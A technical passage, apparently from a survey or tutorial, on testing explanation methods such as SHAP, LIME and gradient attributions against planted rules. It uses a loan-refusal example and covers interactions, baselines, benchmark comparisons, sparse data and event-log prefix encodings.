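With the low-amount, complete-documents baseline, the interaction under AND is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither condition has an effect alone. Under OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because each condition makes the other redundant. For the weighted sum 2H + D, it is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) explains that a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Each feature therefore gets ½ under AND, which is half of the interaction, and also ½ under OR, which is its separate effect of 1 plus half of −1.

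Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested explanation methods on models that classify text by returning probabilities, using 86 cases with planted logical rules. Single-feature Shapley values split the credit evenly under both AND and OR. Pairwise interactions identified the OR rules in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases when calculated from probabilities, and in 89.3% to 100% when calculated from log-odds. Under an OR rule, meeting one condition already takes the probability close to its limit, and log-odds make differences near the limit easier to see. The two scales performed about equally well for AND rules.

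Pairwise interactions can fail too. Suppose the bank refused an application when at least two of three problems were present. For any pair of problems, the interaction is 1 if the third is absent, because both are needed for a refusal. It is −1 if the third is present, because either one is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these values and returns zero for every pair. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the general version of this example.

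Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose an alternative that divides the output among groups of features up to a chosen size. In the three-problem example, it gives each pair 1/3, so the scores add up to the full output of 1. But a pair's positive score does not show that its two problems are sometimes substitutes. For a rule with few inputs, it is safer to print the model's output for every combination and compare that table with the rule.

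### Comparisons that a score needs

In the loan data, guessing gives a precision of 0.5 because the rule uses two of the four inputs. The same precision would be a good result for a rule that uses two of 100 features. In case 5, giving all four inputs equal credit produces a SIM of 0.5. The tester therefore needs to score random attributions, and sometimes equal ones, alongside the real explanations.

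Scoring random attributions can show that a measure is nearly useless. Liu and colleagues scored seven explanation methods, including random attributions, on a neural network trained on correlated features. Their monotonicity measure tests whether features with larger attributions change the model's output more when added in order. On this measure, SHAP scored 0.537 and random attributions scored 0.525, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over ten trials. But on correlation with the exact conditional Shapley values, SHAP scored 0.810 and random attributions scored 0.004.

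The best-performing method also changed with the metric. breakDown, a method that greedily picks the features with the greatest effect, had the best monotonicity, 0.562, but its correlation with the Shapley values was −0.127. Liu and colleagues point out that monotonicity suits the way breakDown works. Using several metrics doesn't solve this problem, because an average would mix scores that measure different things.

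The test by Agarwal and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference answer can affect scores. They compared explanations of a logistic regression with the model's coefficients, using data on applicants for home-equity credit. Feature agreement was 1.000 for plain gradients, 0.910 for LIME, 0.195 for SHAP and 0.149 for random attributions. Using the coefficients as the reference favors gradients, which are proportional to the coefficients in a linear model. A SHAP value is a coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average for that feature. If an applicant has an average value for the feature with the largest coefficient, the correct SHAP value for that feature is zero, but the test counts it as an error.

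However, gradients also did better than SHAP on a second score. Agarwal and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. The change was 0.076 for gradients, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random attributions. If the perturbations are small, this score also favours gradients, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change. It does not test whether SHAP correctly compares the applicant with the average applicant.

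Guessing is too easy to beat, so the tester should also score the earlier correlation ranking, which doesn't use the model. In the loan data, the correlation with refusal is 0.58 for H, 0.58 for D, 0.46 for E and zero for C, so this ranking has perfect top-2 precision in every application. Under XOR it does no better than chance, and a good explanation method can beat it.

As another check, the tester can randomly reassign the labels among the training cases, train a new model and explain it. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, credits randomisation checks of this kind to Julius Adebayo and colleagues. In a shuffled dataset of 10,000 loan applications, the refusal rate for each combination of H and D would be about 25%, typically within one percentage point. A model that learned these rates would have SHAP values of around 0.01 or less, compared with 0.375 for a refusal in the unshuffled data.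 If a method still gave H and D large values, it would not be describing the model. The tester has to make this comparison before converting attributions to shares, because even negligible values add up to 100% as shares.

A score should be reported with its spread over new seeds as well as over test cases. The spread over test cases shows only how much the quality of explanations varies within one model. Katakam generated a new dataset and trained a new model for each of four seeds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report the spread across cases for one model per type of data.

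### Nine methods on three kinds of data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in September 2026. They started with the artificial birds mentioned earlier, whose class depends on the combination of parts. They reduced the pictures to black-and-white silhouettes and removed classes that differed only in colour, leaving 47 of the 50 classes. To make time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the centre, which gave up to 1,251 values. The tabular data used the three-feature threshold rule described earlier.

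For images and time series, the researchers obtained the reference answer by removing one part of the bird and measuring the change in the model's output. When they removed a wing, they redrew the silhouette and traced it again, keeping the original centre so that positions in the two series still corresponded. The models' F1 scores for predicting the class, which combine precision and recall, were 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. A reference based on changes in the model's output works even when the model predicts poorly.

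Four of the nine methods have not come up before. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an input and credits the parts that are visible when the output is high. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial cases near the input and derives an explanation from it. T-SHAP calculates SHAP values for stretches of a time series, and its two variants, ROI and Window, count as separate methods. The table also includes AUC, which measures how well an explanation ranks important locations above randomly chosen ones, with random maps scoring 0.5.

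| Method | Images: SIM | AUC | KL | Time series: SIM | AUC | KL | Tables: SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 | – | – | – | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 | – | – | – | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 | – | – | – | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
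| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 | – | – |
| T-SHAP ROI | – | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 | – | – |
| T-SHAP Window | – | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 | – | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |

On images, LIME came last by SIM and first by AUC and KL. LIME and KernelSHAP divided the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background. They therefore ranked the bird's pixels above the background, which is enough for a high AUC, but they did not divide the credit correctly among the parts.

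Miró-Nicolau and colleagues are probably wrong to attribute the low AUC of the gradient-based methods to a penalty for maps that concentrate on the centre. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, that penalty belongs to another version of AUC, which takes its comparison points from where people looked in other images. A simple blob in the centre scored 0.78 on ordinary AUC but 0.51 on that version.

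The image scores also varied widely. The three gradient-based SIM scores each had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images, close to the maximum of about 0.49 for a score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.38. Most images must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1, so the average describes few of them. The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP, 1.210, is impossible for such a score and matches the figure in the KL column.

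KernelSHAP's SIM of 0.007 on time series was the worst result in the test. The T-SHAP variants, which work with whole stretches of the series, scored about 0.4. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP did poorly because it treated every time step as an independent feature and because they gave it only a small background sample to save computation. The other two scores suggest a more specific cause. An AUC of 0.500 with a standard deviation of only 0.003 results when nearly all time steps have the same attribution, and the high KL suggests that this attribution was close to zero. If KernelSHAP gave nonzero attributions to only about ten of the 1,251 steps, its overlap with evenly spread importance would be at most 0.008. Some implementations limit the number of features that receive nonzero attributions.

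The reference may also have favoured methods that work with stretches or segments, because it gave every point in a part of the bird the same importance. If a model relied only on the tip of a wing, a faithful explanation would overlap little with the reference.

### Why gradients won on tabular data

For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by a hundredth of its range instead of removing it. This step is so small that the change in the model's output is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by 0.01. Converting the changes to shares cancels the 0.01, so the score of 0.980 mostly confirms that two ways of calculating a slope agree.

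If the three features are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, they contribute 0.5, 0.238 and 0.119 under the planted rule. The total is 0.857, which exceeds 0.6, so the case is positive. The first feature's curve is flat at its maximum, so lowering that feature by one step reduces the total by only 0.00006, compared with 0.00124 for the second feature and 0.00062 for the third. If the network's output rises smoothly with the total, the reference gives the three features about 3%, 65% and 32% of the credit.

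If each feature is set to zero instead, only the first reverses the decision on its own. If the network's output is close to 0 or 1 on either side of the threshold, the exact Shapley values with a zero baseline are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their SIM with the reference is 0.37, so a SHAP program that computed these values exactly would do worse in this case than KernelSHAP did on average.

The results fit this interpretation. LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all used zero as the value of an absent feature, and all scored between 0.56 and 0.64 despite working in very different ways. KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples per explanation. This matters less for tables than for images, because three features have only six subsets besides the empty and full ones, and 25 random draws will usually include all six. But the draws represent the subsets unevenly, which adds some error.

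A small-step reference is correct for someone who wants to know what a slight change to the input would do, but it cannot show that KernelSHAP calculates its own quantity badly. To test that, the tester could run the model on all eight feature subsets of each case and calculate the exact zero-baseline values.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

Katakam's May 2026 benchmark compares four common methods with one he proposes, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a filtered gradient. The filter comes from the gradients of all the training cases and keeps the directions in which the model's output usually changes most.

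Each dataset has 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Each case's label is the class with the highest score. In the linear regime, the scores are weighted sums of five features. In the sparse regime, they combine five features through sines, squares and one product. In the interaction regime, they use six features, mostly multiplied in pairs. Katakam added noise to the scores. The networks' test accuracy was 92.1% in the linear regime, 85.1% in the sparse regime and 84.0% in the interaction regime.

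The table gives averages over four seeds. "Top-*k*" is the share of the *k* most important features that the explanation found, where *k* is five, five and six. "Noise" is the share of credit that went to irrelevant features, so lower is better.

| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Top-*k* | Noise | Sparse: rank correlation | Top-*k* | Noise | Interaction: rank correlation | Top-*k* | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
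| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |

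LIME fits a linear formula and, as expected, did well on the linear data, but it came last in the other two regimes. AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation and the lowest noise share in all three regimes. It took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, while SHAP took about 33 seconds.

A rank correlation of around 0.5 may be close to the maximum possible. In the linear regime, 15 features tie at zero in the reference, so an explanation that gives them slightly different amounts can reach only about 0.76. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that. In the sparse regime, each class's score uses only two or three features. If the reference covers only the winning class, the maximum falls to between 0.52 and 0.62. The reference's top five then include features tied at zero, so even a perfect explanation would find only 50% to 65% of the top five if the ties were broken at random.

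The reference also resembles the winning method, AGOP-IxG. In the two non-linear regimes, Katakam computed the reference by multiplying each input by the gradient of the planted score, and AGOP-IxG has the same form apart from its filter. The resemblance can't fully explain its success, because plain input × gradient has that form too and came fourth of five by rank correlation in both regimes. The filter must account for much of AGOP-IxG's advantage. It adds information about which features matter across the training data, which helps when the same features are irrelevant in every case. It might do harm under the two-region rule described earlier, where a feature that matters in one region is irrelevant in the other.

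A lower noise share may even mean a less faithful explanation. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, which a network that had learned only the planted rule could not do. They must have memorised some of the noise, probably with the help of irrelevant features. Katakam makes a similar point about misclassified cases and excludes them from the scores. But the same network may also have used irrelevant features in its correct predictions. The benchmark therefore measures recovery of the planted rule more clearly than faithfulness to the network.

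The planted scores are also not the only correct answer. Labels depend only on which class scores highest, so adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the label. For example, the scores 3*x*, 2*x* and *x* always produce the same winner as 2*x*, *x* and 0, so a network trained only on the labels could learn either set. For a case in the third class, the first set gives *x* credit and the second gives it none.

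Katakam also tested the methods on real income and credit-card default data. He replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. All five methods gave similar results, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. Katakam attributes this to the difference between explaining single cases, which AGOP-IxG was designed to do, and ranking features for a whole dataset.

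## When the data are sparse

The loan data contain many examples of every outcome, with about 2,500 refusals in 10,000 applications. In real data, the condition that decides a case may be much rarer. Suppose documents are missing (D) in 1% of applications instead of half, while half still have a high amount (H). The data are then sparse, meaning they contain too few examples of some combinations of values to show which outcome those combinations lead to.

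An explanation may fail to identify H and D on such data for three reasons. The model may not have learned the rule. The explanation method may have run the model on combinations missing from its training data. Or the model and the method may both be right, but averaging over all applications may hide the result.

### Too few refusals to learn from

With D at 1%, a training set of 1,000 applications contains about ten with missing documents and five refusals. A model that never refuses an application is 99.5% accurate. Its output never changes, so every feature's correct SHAP value is zero, and any ranking of the features reflects only noise. A tester who looked only at the accuracy would think the model had learned the rule and would blame the explanation method for failing to show it.

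Some models cannot isolate five refusals, such as a decision tree that must have at least ten cases in each leaf. A more flexible model may fit all five and still learn the wrong rule. Applicants with missing documents receive a phone call (E) 90% of the time, so there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five refused applicants received one. If they all did, "refuse when H, D and E" fits the training data as well as the planted rule does. The number of refusals also varies by chance, and about one in eight training sets of this size has two or fewer.

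Label accuracy can hide similar gaps even when no class is rare. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) generated images with three classes and six rules, so an image could belong to a class for more than one reason. Two versions of the same network both labelled over 94% of images correctly, but a procedure for identifying the rule behind each image was right 93.7% of the time with one and 54.0% with the other. The procedure used separately trained detectors of visual features, so the lower figure does not prove that the second network followed the wrong rules.

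### Inputs that the model has never seen

Marginal SHAP can create combinations of feature values that are missing from the training data. In a training set of 100 applications, there is a 61% chance that none has both a high amount and missing documents. Suppose an application has missing documents and a low amount. To explain why the bank granted it, marginal SHAP combines its missing documents with high amounts from the background data. Nothing in the training data determines the model's output for that combination. If the output is *g*, the SHAP values are about −*g*/4 for H and +*g*/4 for D. Their size can therefore range from zero to about 0.25, depending on how the model extrapolates.

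Methods that blank out features have a related problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, by Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), describes missingness bias, a systematic distortion in a model's predictions when some of its inputs are removed. Their image classifier correctly recognised a brain tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out parts of the scan that did not show the tumour.

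They measure the bias as the KL divergence between the model's class frequencies on incomplete and complete inputs. For an XGBoost model on one medical table, it was 0.102. Using XGBoost's built-in support for missing values raised it to 0.213, so marking values as missing does not necessarily remove the bias. Retraining on incomplete inputs reduced it to about 0.006. Their own correction, which adjusts the model's outputs without retraining, reduced it to 0.00002.

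However, a model can score badly on this measure without extrapolating. On the original loan data, with D at 50%, a model that follows the rule perfectly has a refusal rate of 25%. If the tester blanks out each feature half the time by setting it to "no", the rate falls to 6.25%, a divergence of 0.12. The model still applies the rule correctly to every input, so the shift comes entirely from the replacement value. A tester who corrects for missingness bias also has to check the corrected model against the rule, because the explanations then describe that model.

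LIME also generates artificial inputs. *OptiLIME* (2020) discusses an alternative that uses only real training cases. Using only real cases makes the explanations stable, but they may describe the model badly where there are few cases.

The conditional version of SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations, but it needs cases that match the values already revealed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if every value in a case is unique, the first feature revealed identifies the case and receives all the credit. Each feature is equally likely to come first, so they all receive the same attribution, whatever the model does.

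A single unique value is enough to distort the result. Suppose the explainer also receives the application number, which the model ignores. For a refused application, conditional SHAP computed from exact matches assigns 0.58 to the application number, 0.33 to the missing documents and only 0.085 to the high amount.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of ten features, but the other seven also received credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data, which made every value unique, gave all ten features identical attributions. Counting similar values as matches reduces this sensitivity, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be. Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose this threshold.

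More data may not help. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a third feature that does not affect the output. The three features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the values 3, −3 and 10, the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0, but exact matching gives 20 to each. Another estimator, which trains a model to predict the output from some of the features, still had not reached the correct values with at least 100,000 cases. The example is extreme, since a value ten standard deviations from the mean almost never occurs, but people often want explanations for rare cases.

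Sparse regions can also make a plot misleading. In the simplest trial by Barr and colleagues, a logistic regression trained on 700 cases depended almost entirely on one feature. The contour plot of its SHAP values was symmetrical except where there were few cases. A logistic regression follows the same formula everywhere, so the irregularities probably came from drawing contours through too few points.

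### Averages that hide a learned rule

Now suppose the model has learned the rule perfectly and the explainer calculates marginal SHAP values exactly. With documents missing in 1% of applications, the values are:

| Amount high (H) | Documents missing (D) | Share of applications | Value for H | Value for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.5% | 0.2525 | 0.7425 |
| yes | no | 49.5% | 0.0025 | −0.0075 |
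| no | yes | 0.5% | −0.2525 | 0.2475 |
| no | no | 49.5% | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

The explanation is clear for a refusal, where the missing documents get about three times as much credit as the high amount because they are the more unusual condition. But the mean absolute values over all applications are only 0.005 for H and 0.010 for D.

A small error in the model can make a distractor rank above both. If the model's output is 0.03 higher for online applications than for branch applications, the channel (C) gets a value of about 0.015 in every case. C then ranks first on average, although D has about 50 times as much influence on a refusal.

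Averages like these weight each case by how often it occurs, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes. If documents are missing with probability *p*, the mean absolute value is *p*/2 for H and *p*(1 − *p*) for D. Neither formula depends on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data does not make the averages larger.

The same thing can happen in real data. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) explains a model that distinguishes real census records from artificial ones. Capital gains mattered little to the model overall, but the explanation of one record showed that they could still matter in parts of the data.

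One possible solution is to balance the data. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends this for medical data with a rare outcome, although its results were checked with plots and a further comparison, not against a planted rule. In the loan example, making half the applications refusals, both in the background and among the cases explained, raises the mean absolute values to about 0.37 for D and 0.13 for H, both well above C. It also changes what the values mean, because each now compares an application with a population in which half are refused. The values for a refusal are about half as large as before.

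The sample of explained cases also has to be large enough to include the rare condition. *φ-Table* (2025) tested samples of 100, 200 and 300 cases on a fixed model. Larger samples gave narrower confidence intervals, and on several datasets they made the direction of weak effects clearer. But if documents are missing in 1% of applications, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance.

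### How event logs become wide tables

Event logs often make sparsity worse, because many models need every case to have the same number of columns. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) describes the main ways to convert a prefix into a table row. Last-state encoding keeps only the latest event. Aggregation encoding summarises all the events so far, for example by counting how often each activity occurred, but discards their order. Index encoding keeps the order by giving each position in the prefix its own set of columns. A categorical variable such as activity type needs a separate column for each possible value.

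Suppose the bank also records which of 50 employees handled each event. For a prefix of four events, index encoding needs 200 columns for this attribute alone. Each application has a 1 in four of them and a 0 in the other 196, so 98% of the entries are zero. Aggregation encoding needs only 50 columns, but at least 46 of them are zero in any application.

Such a table gives a model many accidental patterns to learn. In 1,000 applications, each of the 200 columns contains about twenty 1s. If one of those 20 applications was refused, the refusal rate for that employee at that step is 5%, ten times the overall rate. The five refusals can raise the rate in up to 20 columns this way, even though no employee affects the decision. A model may use these columns, in which case a faithful explanation will name them.

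With index encoding, analysts usually train a separate model for each prefix length, because longer prefixes have more columns. A model for 20-event prefixes can learn only from cases with at least 20 events. If only a tenth of 1,000 cases are that long, the model has 100 training cases, with an average of 0.5 refusals among them. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* uses prefixes of 30 events and also excludes cases whose outcome is already apparent, which reduces the data further.

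Putting all the prefixes in one table avoids dividing the data. In the loan example, 1,000 applications with six events each produce 6,000 rows, but these still cover only five refused applications, each repeated six times. In logs where cases differ in length, longer cases contribute more rows, and Teinemaa and colleagues warn that this biases the model towards them.

### Early studies of process logs

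*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), by Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, was an early study of how these choices affect LIME and SHAP. They trained XGBoost models to predict outcomes in three real logs, from a manufacturer, a hospital and a lender. The manufacturing log had only 220 cases but up to 844 columns. The loan log had 4,685 cases, and index encoding gave it 11 columns for the shortest prefixes and 1,654 for the longest.

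To measure fidelity, Velmurugan and colleagues took the 10% of features that appeared most often in ten explanations of the same case and changed their values to ones outside the range the explanation gave as influential. They then recorded the relative change in the predicted probability. A larger change meant a more faithful explanation. SHAP's average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and LIME's were generally slightly lower. They described the fidelity of both methods as low to moderate.

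Velmurugan and colleagues suggested that sparse data were part of the problem. For the hospital log, they had balanced the classes by discarding training cases, then divided the rest by prefix length. With index encoding, the models were only 67.1% accurate on the training data and 45.8% on the test data. They thought that these models made nearly random predictions for unfamiliar cases, which made fidelity uneven. The manufacturing models, by contrast, were 92.5% accurate on the training data but 61.8% on the test data, which indicates overfitting.

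This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. SHAP's highest average fidelity, 0.56, came from the same hospital models that Velmurugan and colleagues considered nearly random. The measure also has no clear maximum. Suppose an explanation correctly names H and D for every application in the original loan data, and the tester reverses both. The decision changes if H and D were both "yes" or both "no", but not if only one was "yes", so the perfect explanation scores only 0.5 on average. Replacing values can also create unfamiliar inputs, so extrapolation may affect the fidelity score as well as the explanation.

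Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and Reichert (2022), in *Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results*, looked more directly at whether explanations reflect problems in the data. In a log of Italian traffic fines, a feature called "points" was zero about 97% of the time before encoding and 99% of the time in some logs after index encoding. Splitting the cases by prefix length made such imbalances worse, and correlations between features tended to increase with prefix length.

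The published version, *Explainability of Predictive Process Monitoring Results*, covers 18 encoded datasets from three logs. Elkhawaga and colleagues trained logistic regression and XGBoost models and generated explanations twice. In the preprint, SHAP ranked the features in the same order both times for logistic regression. For XGBoost, the top feature was usually the same, but the order of the others changed. The models often relied on features other than those most closely associated with the outcome.

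Elkhawaga and colleagues concluded that problems in the data can make explanations less consistent and useful even when accuracy does not suffer. But two runs are too few to measure how much explanations vary, and the data had no planted rule to check the explanations against. If the models also differed between runs, faithful explanations should have differed too.

### A sparsity sweep

With planted data, the tester can vary the rarity of the deciding condition and the size of the training set separately. The simulations in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* have a similar design. They set the correlation between neighbouring features to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, use 1,000 training cases, and compare the estimates with true Shapley values. A sparsity sweep applies the same approach to rarity and sample size. For the loan rule, the expected numbers of refusals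 in the training data are:

| Documents missing | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Generate about 20 training sets for each entry in the table, using different seeds, and record how many refusals each one actually contains. Include the channel (C) and the call (E) as inputs so that the explanation can make mistakes.
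2. Generate a test set with 1,000 applications for each combination of H and D. A random test set of 10,000 would contain only about 50 refusals when documents are missing in 1% of cases.
3. Measure how often the model agrees with the rule for each combination, and repeat the truth-table checks described earlier.
4. Explain the refused applications separately, using background data with the planted frequencies. Record how often H and D receive the two largest attributions.
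5. Repeat the explanations with the planted rule in place of the trained model, to find the errors that do not come from the model.

The expected attributions depend on how rare the condition is. For a refusal, they are (1 + *p*)/4 for H and 3(1 − *p*)/4 for D, so H's value should fall from 0.375 to about 0.25 as missing documents become rarer.

For refusals, the tester should plot both the model's agreement with the rule and the recovery rate against the number of refusals in the training data. If both are low, the model probably needs more examples of refusals. If agreement is high but recovery is low, the tester should suspect the explanation method or its baseline. If both are high but C still outranks H and D in the overall average, the averaging has hidden the rule.

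Comparing entries with the same number of refusals helps separate the effects of rarity and sample size. For example, there are about five refusals both in 100 cases with documents missing in 10% and in 1,000 cases with documents missing in 1%. A model may find the rule about equally hard to learn from either set, but D's correct mean absolute value is 0.09 in the first and 0.01 in the second. With 100,000 cases at 1%, there are about 500 refusals, but D's correct mean absolute value is still 0.01.

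The size of the background sample also matters. If 1% of applications have missing documents, a background of 100 applications has a 37% chance of including none of them. Without them, the correct values for a refusal barely change, to 0.25 for H and 0.75 for D. But both features then score exactly zero in every application with complete documents, and their overall averages fall by half.

In 99% of the applications, the correct attributions are no larger than 0.0075, so a recovery score averaged over all applications mostly measures whether the method can rank tiny attributions. The results for rare cases therefore need their own row in any report.

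## When the model sees only the start of a sequence

A model can miss a condition because few cases contain it or, in process prediction, because the deciding event has not happened yet.

To predict the outcomes of cases still in progress, the analyst cuts completed cases into prefixes, labels each prefix with the final outcome of its case, and trains a model on them. In the loan data, the bank decides at event 5, so the longest useful prefix has four events.

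Cases 1 and 5 both have a high amount (H), an online application and a phone call (E). The bank refuses case 1 because documents are missing (D) and grants case 5 because they are complete, but it records whether the documents are complete only at event 4. Up to event 3 the two cases are identical, so a model gives them the same output, and a faithful explanation of that output is the same for both. No faithful explanation can therefore include the missing documents before event 4.

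### How a prefix becomes a model input

The three encodings described earlier differ in how much information about the order of events they give the model. Suppose the bank refused applications in which the document check came after the credit check. The table shows what these encodings and a fourth one based on constraints record for two short prefixes.

| Encoding | Credit check, then document check | Document check, then credit check |
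|---|---|---|
| Count of each activity | credit 1, document 1 | credit 1, document 1 |
| Latest event only | document check | credit check |
| One column per position | event 1 credit, event 2 document | event 1 document, event 2 credit |
| Constraint: a document check follows every credit check | 1 | −1 |

With counts, the two rows are identical, so no model can learn the rule from them. The latest event distinguishes the two prefixes only until another event arrives. Teinemaa and colleagues call an encoding with one column per position lossless because an analyst can rebuild the original trace from it.

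Even when an encoding keeps the order of events, that order can still be hard to see in an explanation. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, point out that when each column represents a position, an explainer can find an ordering pattern only as many separate combinations of positions. In a prefix of ten events, a credit check could precede a document check at 45 different pairs of positions. They therefore use the constraint encoding, which gives each ordering pattern its own column. The value is −1 if the trace violates the constraint, 0 if the activity that triggers it never occurs, and otherwise the number of times the trace satisfies it. However, an explanation can then show only the kinds of pattern the analyst chose to include.

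Recurrent networks read events one at a time and update an internal summary, while transformers process all the events together along with their positions. Both can learn from the order of events without position columns. As Stevens and De Smedt (2022) explain in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, these models usually represent each activity as an embedding, a short list of numbers. A reader can't interpret a single number in that list, so the explainer has to hide or reveal the whole event.

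The encoding can also change the correct attribution. If the bank stores the call only with event 2, an encoding of the latest event no longer contains the call at event 3. The best model must then rely on the amount alone, and an explanation that credited the call would be wrong.

### The loan example, event by event

For each prefix length, the best possible model outputs the true probability of refusal given what the bank has recorded. At event 1, that probability is 0.5 for a high amount and 0 for a low one. The average is 0.25, so the amount gets an attribution of +1/4 when it is high and −1/4 when it is low. The channel gets zero at every length.

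At event 2, the call becomes useful because it agrees with the documents in 90% of cases. For a high amount, the probability of refusal is 0.9 after a call and 0.1 without one. The explanation of an output of 0.9 starts from the average output of 0.25. Revealing the high amount first raises the expected output to 0.5, and revealing the call then raises it to 0.9. In the other order, the call raises it to 0.45 and the amount raises it to 0.9. The amount's average effect is (0.25 + 0.45)/2 = 0.35, and the call's is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30.

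The planted rule does not include the call, but 0.30 is the correct attribution because the model uses the call. Event 3 is the same in every case, so it changes nothing. At event 4, the bank records whether documents are missing, and the best model stops using the call. The table gives marginal SHAP values for three applications with high amounts as the sequence progresses.

| Application | Prefix length | Output | H | E | D |
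|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, documents missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – |
| | 2 or 3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |
| | 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Call, documents complete | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – |
| | 2 or 3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |
| | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |
| No call, documents missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – |
| | 2 or 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.30 | – |
| | 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

The amount's attribution changes with the prefix length even though the amount stays the same. In the last application, it falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and then rises to 0.375, because the effect of a high amount depends on what other information the model has received.

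Conditional SHAP gives the same values up to event 3, since the amount and the call are independent. At event 4, it still gives the call 0.133 in the first application, as calculated earlier. A tester who expects the call's credit to disappear needs to use marginal SHAP.

The tester must therefore work out the expected answer separately for each prefix length. If the tester compares every explanation with the full rule, a perfect method has a top-2 precision of 0.5 at lengths 2 and 3, because it names the amount and the call. At length 4 its precision is 1. The method would seem to improve as the case progressed, although its explanations were correct at every length.

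### Explanations that mention later events

An explanation of a short prefix can include a later activity if one model handles all prefix lengths, because the model's input then has a column for every activity. The columns for later activities contain zeros.

In *Exploring Interpretability for Predictive Process Analytics*, Sindhgatta, Ouyang and Moreira (2019) trained a single model on activity counts from prefixes of all lengths in a real loan log. None of the model's six most important activities occurred before event 14. In a LIME explanation of a correct prediction of acceptance after five events, one influential feature was that the bank had not cancelled the application. A different explanation, after 25 events, included an event that had happened, the return of an offer.

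The single model was generally more accurate than separate models for each length, but Sindhgatta and colleagues judged it unsuitable for short prefixes. The explanation may well have been faithful to the model, since a model can use a zero like any other value. But if an activity never occurs before event 14, its absence at event 5 shows only that the case is at an early stage.

In the loan data, such credit can come from the choice of background data. Suppose a model uses the documents when the bank has recorded them and the call otherwise. An analyst explains the model's prediction for a three-event prefix with a high amount and a call. If the background data contain only three-event prefixes, the marginal values are 0.35 for the amount, 0.30 for the call and 0 for the documents. If half of the background prefixes have four events, the values become 0.33, 0.23 and 0.08.

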